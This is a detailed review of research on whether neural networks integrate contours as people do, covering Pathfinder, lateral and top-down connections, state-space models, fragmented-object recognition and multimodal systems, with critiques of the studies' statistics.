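*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced Pathfinder, a task that tests whether a network can join separate fragments into a line when no other cue in the picture reveals the answer. Most of the convolutional networks tested failed the hardest version, and those that succeeded were very large. The researchers' own network, which had connections between units in the same layer, succeeded with a tiny fraction of the weights. Later work found that networks without these connections can learn similar tasks with the right training, so the missing connections may not be why the other networks failed.

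### Pathfinder and the cluttered letters

A Pathfinder image is a black square, 150 pixels wide, with two white dots and 150 short white dashes. The dashes form two long, curving paths and many distractor paths a third as long. The network has to decide whether the dots mark both ends of one long path or one end of each long path. The task has three versions, with 6, 9 or 14 dashes in each long path. Each version has 900,000 training images and 100,000 test images.

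A program draws the paths one dash at a time. It picks the angle θᵢ of each new dash at random, but favours angles close to that of the previous dash:

$$P(\theta_i) \propto \max\left(\cos\left(c\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i-1})\right),\, 0\right)$$

A larger c gives a straighter path. The program also starts the two long paths close together. Otherwise, dots on different paths would tend to be further apart than dots on the same path, and a network could get many answers right from distance alone.

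Local statistics do not distinguish the two kinds of image either. If the dots are on the same path, one long path has a dot at each end and the other has none, and if they are on different paths, each has one dot. Either way, the image has two path ends with dots and two without, plus the bare ends of the distractors. A network that only added up evidence from small patches, as a BagNet does, would receive much the same patches from both.

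Longer paths are harder partly because their ends can lie further apart, so a unit needs a larger receptive field to cover both. The number of possible shapes also grows exponentially with length. If each dash could continue in only three directions, a path of six dashes could take 3⁵ = 243 shapes, a path of nine 6,561 and a path of fourteen about 1.6 million. A network could avoid having to learn a great many whole paths by learning when two neighbouring dashes belong together and applying that rule at every joint.

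Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, added a task in which that rule is misleading. Two letters overlap, and the network has to decide whether two dots lie on the same one. Warping and coarse pixels degrade the strokes, and a stroke of one letter may appear to continue into a stroke of the other, but someone who knows what the letters look like can still separate them. In the hardest version, the program rotates, scales and slants each letter independently and varies the distance between them more widely.

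### Feedforward networks on Pathfinder

A feedforward network passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. Linsley and colleagues tested 15 small feedforward networks with one, three or five layers. Some had filters 10, 15 or 20 pixels wide, and others used special operations to take in a wider area. They also tested ResNets and three networks designed to label every pixel of an image (FCN, U-Net and SegNet). The table compares these networks with the researchers' own, the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU), on paths of 14 dashes. "Solved" means high or near-perfect accuracy.

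| Network | Result on 14-dash paths | Parameters, relative to the hGRU |
|---|---|---|
| hGRU, 8 rounds of processing | Solved | 1 |
| Small networks, 1 layer | No better than chance | 1 to 10 |
| Small networks, 3 layers | Little better | 1 to 10 |
| Small network, 5 layers, largest filters | Close to solving it | 1 to 10 |
| ResNet-152 | Solved | Nearly 1,000 |
| FCN | Solved | 200 |
| U-Net | Solved | Over 350 |
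| SegNet | Solved | 400 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did not solve this version. The one-layer networks learned the six-dash version but performed at chance on nine dashes, where most of the three-layer networks succeeded. Longer paths thus required more depth. When the researchers cut ResNet-152 to half its size, it still solved the nine-dash version but not the fourteen-dash one. U-Net solved the task at a fifth of its original size, but was still more than ten times the size of the hGRU.

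Four large feedforward networks solved the hardest version, so the experiment shows that they are inefficient at the task rather than incapable of it. Their inefficiency also depends on how they are trained. Kim and colleagues found that ResNet-50 could solve all three versions after training on about 54,000 images, whereas Linsley and colleagues' ResNet-50 had failed with 900,000. Kim and colleagues tried four learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, and went through the images up to 48 times instead of four. Their images may also have differed in other ways, but the training procedure probably explains some of the earlier failure. U-Net, by contrast, solved the task with the large training set but struggled with the small one.

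### How the hGRU spreads a label along a path

The hGRU is a single layer whose units exchange signals with their neighbours over several rounds. Its lateral connections are modelled on those in the visual cortex. Before the first round, 25 filters process the image, 24 of which detect edges at 12 different angles. Their output, X, stays the same throughout. The layer also has a state, H⁽²⁾, with one value for each filter at each position, which changes from round to round. Each round t has four steps:

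1. **Select.** A gate G⁽¹⁾, with values between 0 and 1, controls how much of each part of the previous state the layer passes on: $G^{(1)} = \sigma(U^{(1)} * H^{(2)}[t-1] + b^{(1)})$.
2. **Suppress.** A set of learned weights, W, adds up the selected activity in a 15-by-15 neighbourhood around each unit. The layer subtracts a multiple of the total from X:

$$C^{(1)} = W * \left(G^{(1)} \odot H^{(2)}[t-1]\right), \qquad H^{(1)} = \tanh\left(X - C^{(1)}(\alpha H^{(2)}[t-1] + \mu)\right)$$

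3. **Excite.** The same weights add up the new activity around each unit, and the layer combines the total with the unit's own activity:

$$C^{(2)} = W * H^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{H}^{(2)} = \tanh\left(\kappa H^{(1)} + \beta C^{(2)} + \omega H^{(1)} C^{(2)}\right)$$

4. **Blend.** A second gate, G⁽²⁾, sets how far the result replaces the previous state:

$$H^{(2)}[t] = \eta_t\left((1 - G^{(2)}) \odot H^{(2)}[t-1] + G^{(2)} \odot \tilde{H}^{(2)}\right)$$

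Here ∗ is convolution, ⊙ multiplies matching values, and σ and tanh keep values within fixed limits; α, μ, κ, β, ω and η are learned numbers. The product of H⁽¹⁾ and C⁽²⁾ in the third step is large only where a unit and its neighbours are both active. This would let activity travel along the dashes without spreading into the empty space around them.

The layer uses the same weights in every round, so extra rounds add almost no weights. A 15-by-15 neighbourhood with 25 input and 25 output channels would need 140,625 weights. The hGRU reduces this to 73,125 by making the weight from one channel to another equal to the weight in the opposite direction.

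Consider a path of nine dashes with a dot at each end. Suppose, as a simplification, that each dot starts a label that travels one dash per round:

| Round | Dashes with the first dot's label | Dashes with the second dot's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1–2 | 8–9 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 7–9 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 6–9 |
| 4 | 1–5 | 5–9 |

The labels meet at dash 5 in the fourth round. The final decision depends on the strongest activity anywhere in the image, so a signal at the meeting point is enough to show that the dots share a path. If the dots are on different paths, each label spreads to the end of its path without a dot, and the labels meet only if one leaks across a gap.

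By this estimate, paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes should take 3, 4 and 7 rounds. The hGRU needed 4, 6 and 8, but Linsley and colleagues tried only those three numbers. The trend is consistent with a spreading label, though the hGRU's actual signals may be less regular. Kim and colleagues looked for the process more directly by showing a similar network images with a single dot. The network gradually linked the path's segments while suppressing the clutter. People also need more time to trace a curve when its ends are further apart.

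Training produced connections much like the association field. Units excited neighbours that lay in line with them and suppressed neighbours at right angles, although the design did not require this. The pattern was clearer when Linsley and colleagues trained the hGRU to find contours in photographs. A standard gated recurrent unit did worse, even with the same number of rounds and equally large neighbourhoods, so the form of the interactions also mattered.

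### Lateral and top-down connections

Top-down connections, the feedback from later layers to earlier ones, allow a rough guess about which letter is present to strengthen the strokes that belong to it. Kim and colleagues built a network with both kinds of connection and then disabled one or both:

| Network | Pathfinder | Cluttered letters |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral and top-down | Solved | Solved |
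| Lateral only | Solved | Struggled even on the easy version |
| Top-down only | Struggled with longer paths | Solved |
| Neither | Struggled | Struggled |
| ResNet-18, U-Net | Struggled with longer paths | Solved |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | Solved | Not solved |

In the first four rows, lateral connections help when the only guide is how one fragment continues into the next, and top-down connections help when the network can use the shape of a familiar object. Two control experiments support this reading of the letters task. When the letters did not touch, or when they differed in brightness, none of the networks had much trouble as the task got harder, so the difficulty must come from overlapping strokes that a network cannot tell apart locally.

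The last two rows show that neither kind of connection is necessary. U-Net has something close to a single round of top-down feedback, but ResNet-18 has none and still solved the letters. ResNet-50 also solved them once it had four times as many training images. The connections let a network learn both tasks from a limited number of examples. The complete network did this with less than a tenth of the parameters of the ResNets and U-Net.

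It also made decisions more like people's. Kim and colleagues recruited 648 people online and collected 20 judgements of each image. On the hardest Pathfinder images, the network with only lateral connections accounted for 72% of the explainable variation in people's accuracy from image to image, and the complete network for 62%. ResNet-152 accounted for 43% and ResNet-50 for 23%, although both had also solved the task. A high score on Pathfinder is therefore weak evidence that a network traces contours the way people do.

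### From failure to success in the Long Range Arena

Pathfinder is also hard for transformers, even though attention lets them link any two parts of an image directly. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) tested them on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, each presented as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. In that sequence, a pixel and the one directly below it are 32 places apart, and the network has to learn that they are neighbours. A standard transformer got 71.4% of the answers right, and the best of ten more efficient variants got 77.1%, where guessing would give 50%. On Path-X, a larger version with 16,384 pixels per image, none of the transformers learned anything.

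Tay and colleagues kept many of the training settings fixed and left out pretraining, in which a network first learns from other data or another task. They warned that different settings might change the results. The following year, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) reported 88% on Path-X with a new kind of network called S4. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) reached 98.5% with a simplified design in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*.

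Both are state-space models, which carry a running summary, h, along the sequence. At each pixel u, the model updates the summary and produces an output, y:

$$h_k = A h_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C h_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} C A^{j} B\, u_{k-j}$$

The summary starts at zero, and the sum on the right is a convolution whose filter can extend back to the first pixel. A state-space layer is therefore both recurrent and convolutional. It has no rounds in which neighbouring units in the image excite one another, so its success shows that a network can trace long paths without anything like an association field.

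Success also depended on how the network was trained. *Spectral State Space Models* (2023) cites experiments in which a related design made progress on Path-X only with special choices for the starting values of the weights, the way the equations expressed the weights, and the scaling of the signals. The design could represent a solution without these choices, but ordinary training did not find it.

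*Never Train from Scratch* (2023) makes a similar case for pretraining. Its networks, including transformers, first trained on the benchmark's own data without the labels. This greatly improved several architectures and let simple ones match more complicated ones. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) reported 88.4% on the small Pathfinder images with a network derived from the transformer. So the low scores of 2020 reflected the training at least as much as the architecture.

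### A feedforward network that detects contours

*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) examines the same question in AlexNet, using displays much closer to those of Field, Hayes and Hess. Each display had 256 Gabor patches on a slightly irregular grid. In half the displays, 12 patches lined up along a path. Each of these was paired with a display that had patches in the same places but with random orientations along the path, so neither position nor density could distinguish the two.

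The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activity of each layer to tell the two kinds of display apart. When AlexNet had random weights, the classifier's accuracy was no higher than 60% on any layer. Training the network on ImageNet raised accuracy on the best layer to 68%. The researchers then fine-tuned the network by continuing to train all its weights on the contour task. Accuracy on the best layer rose to 94.3%, although the network had no lateral or top-down connections.

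A network could have got this result by a shortcut, such as looking for neighbouring patches with similar angles. Doshi and colleagues tested for this by shifting the patches on the path sideways by up to 8 pixels, half a patch's width. Neighbouring patches were still close together and similar in angle, but they no longer lay on a smooth curve. Accuracy fell steadily as the shifts grew and was near chance at 8 pixels, so the network had been relying on good continuation.

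They also examined what made this possible by building "PinholeNets", versions of AlexNet with the same number of layers but much smaller receptive fields. The table shows the width of the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer and the accuracy of fine-tuned networks that used that layer to detect contours:

| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Contour detection | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
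| PinholeNet | 11 | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| PinholeNet | 17 | 57.0% | 49.3% |
| PinholeNet | 31 | 61.8% | 54.5% |
| PinholeNet | 33 | 70.7% | 53.9% |
| AlexNet, half-trained on ImageNet | 195 | 89.3% | 50.2% |

The half-trained AlexNet detected contours far better than the two PinholeNets with the widest receptive fields, even though it classified photographs less accurately, so better object recognition cannot explain its advantage. The PinholeNets still did worse than AlexNet when the researchers used a later layer that combined information from the entire image, so it is not enough for a network to see the whole display at the end. Doshi and colleagues conclude that receptive fields should grow gradually, so that early layers can link a few patches and later layers can link the resulting pieces.

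Seventy-eight people chose which of two displays contained a path, and they did worse as the path curved more sharply. A network fine-tuned on many degrees of curvature hardly shared this weakness, and its responses to individual displays correlated only weakly with people's accuracy (0.19). The researchers then fine-tuned 16 networks on a single curvature each, from 0 to 30 degrees between neighbouring patches. The network trained at 20 degrees had a correlation of 0.77, close to the maximum of about 0.79 possible given how consistent people's answers were.

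The close match is impressive because none of these networks learned from human responses. But Doshi and colleagues picked out 20 degrees by comparing the networks with people, so the experiment does not explain why human vision would favour that curvature. It shows that a feedforward network can behave in a human-like way on this task. They say that lateral and top-down connections may still be important in the brain.

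Fine-tuning does not reliably produce such behaviour on every grouping task. People find it harder to judge a tiny offset between two lines when a shape surrounds them, but easier again when more copies of the shape appear alongside. AlexNet never learned to judge the offset in a crowded display. The deeper VGG-19 did, but typically about two of every eight identical training runs clearly reproduced the human pattern.

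### A high score without a general idea of closure

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) had already shown how easily fine-tuning can mislead. They drew figures with three to nine straight sides, some closed and some with a gap, among 10 to 25 stray lines. After fine-tuning on 14,000 of these pictures, a ResNet-50 distinguished closed from open figures with 99.95% accuracy. People shown two pictures, each for a tenth of a second, picked the closed figure 88% of the time.

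The researchers then tested the network on 15 new versions of the task without further training. It did well on some, including those with smooth curves, extra corners or no stray lines. It did moderately worse when the figure was too large. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the thickness or colour of the lines, or drew a curved figure with dashes. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black. The researchers adjusted the network's decision threshold for each version, so a poorly chosen threshold cannot explain the failures.

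The dashed figures are the most relevant to contour integration, since the network had to join fragments to recognize that they were closed. In another version, the network remained accurate when a dashed closed figure appeared as a distractor, but a network that did not recognize dashed figures as closed would also have remained accurate.

Funke and colleagues found that a network could do well on the original task without any long-range linking. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached close to 90% accuracy. Every stray line had sides at least 32 pixels long, so a line that ended after a shorter side almost certainly belonged to an open figure. When the stray lines had short sides, the BagNet failed but ResNet-50 still succeeded, so ResNet-50 did not seem to depend on this cue, though it is unclear what it used instead.

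Doshi and colleagues used paired displays that rule out this kind of shortcut, so their study is the stronger evidence for contour integration. However, they did not vary the size, spacing or fineness of the patches, and their AlexNet might be as sensitive to such changes as ResNet-50 was to line thickness.

### What networks can compute, learn and use

Architecture clearly affects how easily a network learns contour integration, but feedforward networks and transformers can learn it. Depth and gradually widening receptive fields can substitute for lateral connections, though this usually requires many more parameters.

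Networks trained only on photographs integrate contours much less well than their architectures allow. When Doshi and colleagues tested such networks, the best layer of ResNet-50 supported 69% accuracy on the contour displays, almost the same as AlexNet. A vision transformer reached only 58%, even though it can link distant patches. Other transformers may do better, since *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) cites comparisons in which contour integration improved with more training data and larger models. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), a study relevant to recognizing fragmented objects, also emphasizes data more than architecture.

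It is harder to establish whether a network uses contour integration to classify photographs, because a linear classifier can find information in a layer even when that information doesn't affect the network's own answer. The PinholeNets, like the BagNets, show that a network can classify many ImageNet photographs using only small patches. A PinholeNet with a receptive field of 31 pixels could barely detect contours, but its ImageNet accuracy was within a few percentage points of a fully trained AlexNet's. AlexNet might still use contours for some photographs. To find out, researchers would have to disrupt the contour signals inside the network and see which classifications changed.

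This complicates the first step from weak grouping to texture bias. Ordinary networks can learn contour integration, so they are not forced to rely on local cues. Their training images may cause both their poor grouping and their reliance on local cues, in which case the poor grouping would not explain the reliance.

### Would a network that traces contours resist attack?

Two searches of the preprint literature found no study of adversarial attacks on networks trained on Pathfinder, though a wider search might find one. The failures that Funke and colleagues reported are not evidence about adversarial attacks, because a thicker line is a large, visible change that was not computed to fool the network.

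The result could go either way. A small change to the pixels leaves the path clearly visible, so a network that followed it well might be unaffected. But a process that passes a label from dash to dash depends on every joint. If each joint independently passed the label correctly 99% of the time, the label would cross all 8 joints of a 9-dash path 92% of the time, and all 13 joints of a 14-dash path 88% of the time. An attacker would only have to block the weakest joint or create a false bridge from one path to the other.

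Comparing the hGRU with ResNet-152 would be useful because both solve the hardest version of Pathfinder but seem to do so in different ways. If lateral linking itself protects against attack, the hGRU should have higher robust accuracy than ResNet-152 under the same attack and budget. The experiment would have to check for gradient masking, because the hGRU squashes its signals in every round, which could weaken the gradients that an attack follows.

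## Can networks trained on photographs recognise objects from broken outlines?

Most networks trained on photographs cannot recognise objects from broken outlines, at least without extra training, although people do it easily. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) showed objects drawn in separate fragments to 50 people and 1,038 networks. The experiment tests whether learning to classify photographs also teaches a network to join fragments well enough to recognise a shovel or a boot, whereas Pathfinder tests whether a network can learn to trace a curve when that is its only task.

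### Objects drawn in dots and dashes

The researchers began with colour photographs of 48 everyday objects on a blank background, four from each of 12 categories such as bananas, hats and sewing machines. A program found the contours by passing striped filters over each photograph at many angles. For each position and angle φ, it combined the outputs of two filters, G, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

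$$C(x,y,\varphi) = \sqrt{\left[G_{0} * I\right]^2(x,y,\varphi) + \left[G_{\pi/2} * I\right]^2(x,y,\varphi)}$$

Here I is the photograph in greyscale and ∗ is convolution. C is large wherever an edge at angle φ passes through the point, whichever side of the edge is lighter. The program then placed fragments along the contours, favouring the strongest contours. The fragments were either segments (short lines along the contour) or phosphenes (dots with no direction). The densest images had as many fragments as would fit without overlapping. Eight sparser versions had between 12% and 77% of that number.

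Twenty-five people saw the segments and 25 saw the dots. Everyone also saw complete contour drawings and the original photographs. Each image appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The person then chose one of the 12 categories, so random guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

Everyone saw the sparsest images first, so they had already seen each object eight times when they reached the densest version. To check whether this practice helped, the researchers tested ten new people on only the densest fragments, the contour drawings and the photographs. They found no difference between the two groups. A test of ten people could easily miss a small benefit, but only a very large one could explain the gap between people and most networks.

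### Two ways to test a network

In zero-shot testing, the network labels each image as usual with one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which is then converted to one of the 12 categories using a fixed table. This works only for networks that produce ImageNet labels, so only 621 could be tested this way.

In decoder-fit testing, the researchers discarded the network's answer and trained a linear classifier, the decoder, to name the category from the activity of the network's last hidden layer. They trained it on 120 new fragmented images at each density, ten per category, and left the rest of the network unchanged. This method works for all 1,038 networks.

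Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of each test, where x is the percentage of fragments shown and ln is the natural logarithm. The network curves cover the ready-trained networks that the researchers took from public libraries. The last three columns apply the formulas:

| | Fitted accuracy | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | 100% of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 ln x − 0.51 | 21% | 52% | 83% |
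| Networks, zero-shot | 0.04 ln x − 0.03 | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| Networks, decoder-fit | 0.09 ln x + 0.03 | 25% | 35% | 44% |

Doubling the number of fragments adds about 20 percentage points to people's accuracy (0.29 × ln 2), but only 6 points for decoder-fit networks and 3 for zero-shot ones. The human curve is close to the averages in an earlier report on the experiment, *Current DNNs are Unable to Integrate Visual Information Across Object Discontinuities* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2024), which were 24% for the sparsest images and 83% for the densest.

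The 2025 paper says that with 35% of the fragments, networks were "barely above chance even with decoder adaptation". This does not match the paper's own curve, where networks with fitted decoders reach 35% accuracy, about four times chance. On the sparsest images, these networks did about as well as people.

The decoder had an advantage over people because it learned from labelled fragmented images of the same 12 categories, while people had only 24 practice trials, all with other categories. A decoder could learn that bananas produce a long, thin scatter of marks and bowls a wide one, which might be enough to beat guessing on the sparsest images without joining any fragments. But 120 examples are very few for a classifier with hundreds or thousands of inputs, so a decoder trained on more might do better. Decoder-fit accuracy therefore shows that a layer contains some useful information,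 but it doesn't measure how much.

Zero-shot testing is closer to what people did, but it penalises networks for never having seen such images. In the 2024 report, 14 networks averaged 90% on the colour photographs but 51% on the contour drawings, even before the outlines were broken. People were close to perfect on both. With broken outlines, the networks fell almost to chance. The background colour does not seem to be the problem, because a few networks tested with a red background instead of a black one did equally well.

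The best network came closer to human scores than the average network did. Across all conditions, including complete contours and colour photographs, the average person scored 59%. The best decoder-fit network, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt, scored 55%. No zero-shot network in the main set scored above 36%.

### What integration bias measures

Integration bias is a network's accuracy on objects drawn in segments minus its accuracy on objects drawn in dots. People did better with segments, and so did networks on average. The difference was 1.96 standard deviations for people, 1.55 for decoder-fit networks and 0.84 for zero-shot ones.

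Lonnqvist and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of contour integration, since people and animals link fragments much more readily when the fragments line up. But a segment also shows the angle of the contour at that point, which a dot does not. A network could use those angles as local clues to the category without linking any segments.

The ladder test described by Hess and colleagues, in which every segment is turned at right angles to the contour, could separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include it. An observer that links aligned fragments should lose most of the advantage it gets from seeing segments instead of dots, whereas a decoder trained on the rotated segments could still use their angles. Dots that are close together can also form a visible curve, so a network that grouped dots and segments equally well would have an integration bias of zero.

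Networks with a larger integration bias also had higher accuracy overall, with a correlation of 0.694 according to the conference poster by Lonnqvist and colleagues. The researchers take this as evidence that contour integration explains why some networks do better, but the two quantities come from the same scores. If S is accuracy on segments and D is accuracy on dots, then across networks

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(S - D,\ \frac{S + D}{2}\right) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S) - \mathrm{Var}(D)}{2}$$

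The correlation is therefore positive whenever networks' scores vary more on segments than on dots. This is likely if dots are harder for every network, because scores on dots will then cluster near chance. A correlation with a separate test would be more informative.

People may also rely on more than the links between neighbouring fragments. In *Categorical object properties outweigh local visual information in object recognition*, Scialom, Merchant and colleagues (2024) tested 50 people with 48 fragmented objects from 12 categories and found that properties of the category mattered more than local information. Someone who knows what binoculars look like may recognise them from the overall arrangement of the marks, and this knowledge could then help to group the fragments.

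### Dataset size and robustness to corruptions

The best predictor of a network's decoder-fit accuracy was the number of different images in its training set. The correlation was 0.814, so dataset size accounts for about 66% of the variation between networks. The amount of computation per image had a correlation of only 0.334. Networks began to approach human accuracy only with training sets of about five billion images. Integration bias also rose with dataset size, with a correlation of 0.594.

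Architecture made little difference. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%. Their integration biases, 10.1 and 7.8 points, did not differ significantly at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.016). Networks with receptive fields more like those in monkey V1 did not do significantly better.

Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn contour integration from data and do not need lateral connections. The second claim is well supported, since Doshi and colleagues trained an ordinary AlexNet to detect contours. It is less certain that the number of training images is what matters. Many of the billion-image collections come from the web, and some networks are trained on them to match pictures to captions. These networks differ from ImageNet classifiers in the kind of images they are trained on and the task they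 learn, as well as in the number of images. Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained 514 networks themselves, on anything from about 500 images to a whole dataset. Comparing these networks within one dataset and architecture would better isolate the effect of the number of images, but the main correlation combines them with all the others.

The researchers compared integration bias with accuracy on ImageNet-C for 50 of the networks and found a correlation of 0.671, which they report under the heading "Contour integration leads to increased robustness". ImageNet-C contains common corruptions, not adversarial attacks, so the result is not evidence about adversarial robustness.

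Even for corruptions, the word "leads" is too strong. The paper's appendix reports almost the same correlation, 0.67, between integration bias and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network that is better at classifying clean photographs will usually be better at classifying damaged ones too, so integration bias may have no separate connection with robustness. The partial correlation measures what remains when clean accuracy is held constant. For bias b, accuracy on corrupted images c and accuracy on clean images a, it is

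$$r_{bc \cdot a} = \frac{r_{bc} - r_{ba}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ba}^2)(1 - r_{ca}^2)}}$$

The paper does not give the correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy for these networks. If it were 0.95, for example, the partial correlation would be

$$\frac{0.671 - 0.67 \times 0.95}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.67^2)(1 - 0.95^2)}} \approx 0.15$$

With 50 networks, a correlation of 0.15 would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. A larger training set could plausibly improve integration bias, clean accuracy and corrupted accuracy, even if none of them affects the others.

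The choice of networks may also have strengthened the correlation, because correlations tend to be larger in a sample chosen to include extremes. The researchers picked 20 networks to cover a wide range of scores on the fragmented objects, added two so that the sample included the best network of every chosen architecture, and included 28 they trained themselves.

The same six researchers have since described their results quite differently. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) is a conference abstract that again covers 50 people and 1,038 networks. In it, they write that networks integrate contours "in a manner seemingly independent of their overall object recognition ability". They suggest that recognising contours and recognising objects may be two distinct processes, in people as well as networks.

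That is hard to reconcile with the 0.67 correlation with ImageNet accuracy, and the abstract contains no new analysis to explain the change. The claim may refer to the colour photographs, which the networks recognised perfectly whether or not they could recognise the fragments. The PinholeNets showed a similar split between classifying photographs and detecting contours.

### Training on fragmented photographs

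To test cause and effect more directly, Lonnqvist and colleagues converted about 1.24 million ImageNet photographs into dots and segments and trained several ResNet-18s on different combinations. In the fullest version, the network saw each photograph in three forms and had to give the correct label for all of them. Its loss was the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{photographs}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dots}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{segments}}$$

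The networks were trained only on the densest fragments but tested on every density. They got better at recognising fragmented objects without any decoder, and they acquired an integration bias, which a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs lacked. Their accuracy on colour photographs fell slightly.

Training on fragments also raised shape bias on the cue-conflict test, to above that of the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on repainted photographs to make it use shape. That ResNet-50 had an integration bias barely half as large as people's, and three shape-biased networks in the 2024 report were not meaningfully better than others at recognising fragmented objects. Training for shape bias was therefore much less effective at improving the use of fragments.

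The fragments have no surface texture, such as fur or bark, so the networks might have learned to use shape only because a large share of their training images lacked texture. The researchers tested this by training other ResNet-18s on complete contour drawings, which also lack texture. Shape bias and integration bias rose much less than in the networks trained on fragments, so breaking up the contours seems to have mattered.

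However, shape bias also rose in the network trained on photographs and dots, whose training included no oriented segments, so what it learned cannot depend on segments that point along the contour. It may have learned to connect nearby marks of any kind, or to use the coarse arrangement of marks across the image. The cue-conflict test does not distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison with ordinary training is also flawed. The network trained only on photographs used stochastic gradient descent to adjust its weights, while all the others used AdamW. Some of the difference between this network and the others could therefore be due to the optimiser. The comparison between fragments and complete contours does not have this problem.

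These ResNet-18s would be good subjects for a test of adversarial fragility because they became better at using fragments without adversarial training. The paper doesn't report their robust accuracy or their accuracy on ImageNet-C.

### Changing the structure of the training images

Other tests require a network to draw the missing part of a contour instead of naming the object. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, cite work in which networks trained on natural scenes filled in missing contours, but add that researchers still disagree about the extent of this ability.

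Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, studied masked autoencoders, which are transformers that learn by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. They hid one segment of a contour and rotated five distant segments without changing the two nearest the gap. The network's reconstruction changed, so it was using more than the neighbouring fragments. In the examples shown, the reconstruction was most coherent when all the segments lined up.

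They then changed what the network learned from. Starting with the same trained network, they continued training one copy on 100,000 natural images and another on "texforms" of those images, which keep some of the texture and coarse form but scramble the objects' overall structure. Both copies then had to complete Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs make people see the edges of a shape that is not there. The researchers used 20 versions with straight, inward-curving or outward-curving sides:

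| Continued training | Match with the expected contour (F1) | Distance from the expected contour | Edge strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.516 | 4.1 pixels | 0.152 |
| Texforms | 0.263 | 6.3 pixels | 0.043 |

F1 is 1 when the network draws the whole expected contour and no other edges. The copy trained on texforms did worse on all three measures than the copy trained on natural images, although both had seen the same number of images. When one arm of a cross was hidden, the original network and the copy trained on natural images tended to restore the arm, which makes the cross symmetrical, while the copy trained on texforms continued the nearby straight edge across the gap.

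This experiment supports part of the argument from dataset size. Contour completion depends on what the training images contain, and coherent objects seem to matter as well as the number of images. But the variation in the results comes from different test figures, and no training run was repeated, so chance in training could explain some of the difference between the two copies. All training also started from a network that could already complete contours, so the experiment shows how that ability can weaken but doesn't show how it first develops.

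The ability to complete contours also does not seem to guarantee good object recognition. Other researchers tested a masked autoencoder of the same size on solid black silhouettes, and it recognised only 38.8%, far fewer than an ordinary ResNet-50. However, its features may be badly suited to the simple classifier used in that test.

### Newer multimodal systems

The best zero-shot result on the fragmented objects came from GPT-4o, a general-purpose system that takes both images and text. Lonnqvist and colleagues gave a version from May 2024 the same instructions as the human participants, and its accuracy was almost the same as theirs. The images were unpublished at the time, so GPT-4o could not have memorised them, but it might have learned from similar drawings. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so it is unclear which part of the training made the difference.

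GPT-4o is now an old system, but nobody appears to have published the same test on a newer one, or a reply to the paper. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) is the closest recent study. It tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues had used, from 16 categories. The large multimodal systems answered in words, while the smaller image networks used a simple classifier fitted to another 80 silhouettes.

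The researchers also measured error consistency, which shows whether a model fails on the same images as people. It compares the observed agreement between their right and wrong answers with the agreement expected from their accuracies alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected. Pairs of people averaged 0.489.

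| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Masked autoencoder | 38.8% | 0.188 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.1% | 0.478 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched the consistency between people. Newer versions were not always more human-like, as the two Claude models show. With only 80 images, differences of a few points in accuracy mean little.

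Recognising a filled silhouette does not require closure, the completion of incomplete shapes, because its outline is already unbroken. Athreya and Malladi nonetheless present the silhouettes as a test of closure. ResNet-50 did slightly better than people on this test, although networks of its kind do badly on fragmented objects. High scores on silhouettes therefore do not show that newer systems can integrate contours.

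Some other benchmarks for multimodal systems do break up the image. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) includes a Gestalt Completion test that covers parts of a silhouette with white strokes. Its Snowy Pictures test hides parts behind white rectangles and adds short black lines as clutter. Both have a setting that gradually increases the damage, much like the fragment densities used by Lonnqvist and colleagues. However, the visible parts are still solid pieces of the object, so a system might recognise a handle or a wheel without joining the pieces. The tests also don't compare aligned segments with dots, so they can't measure integration bias.

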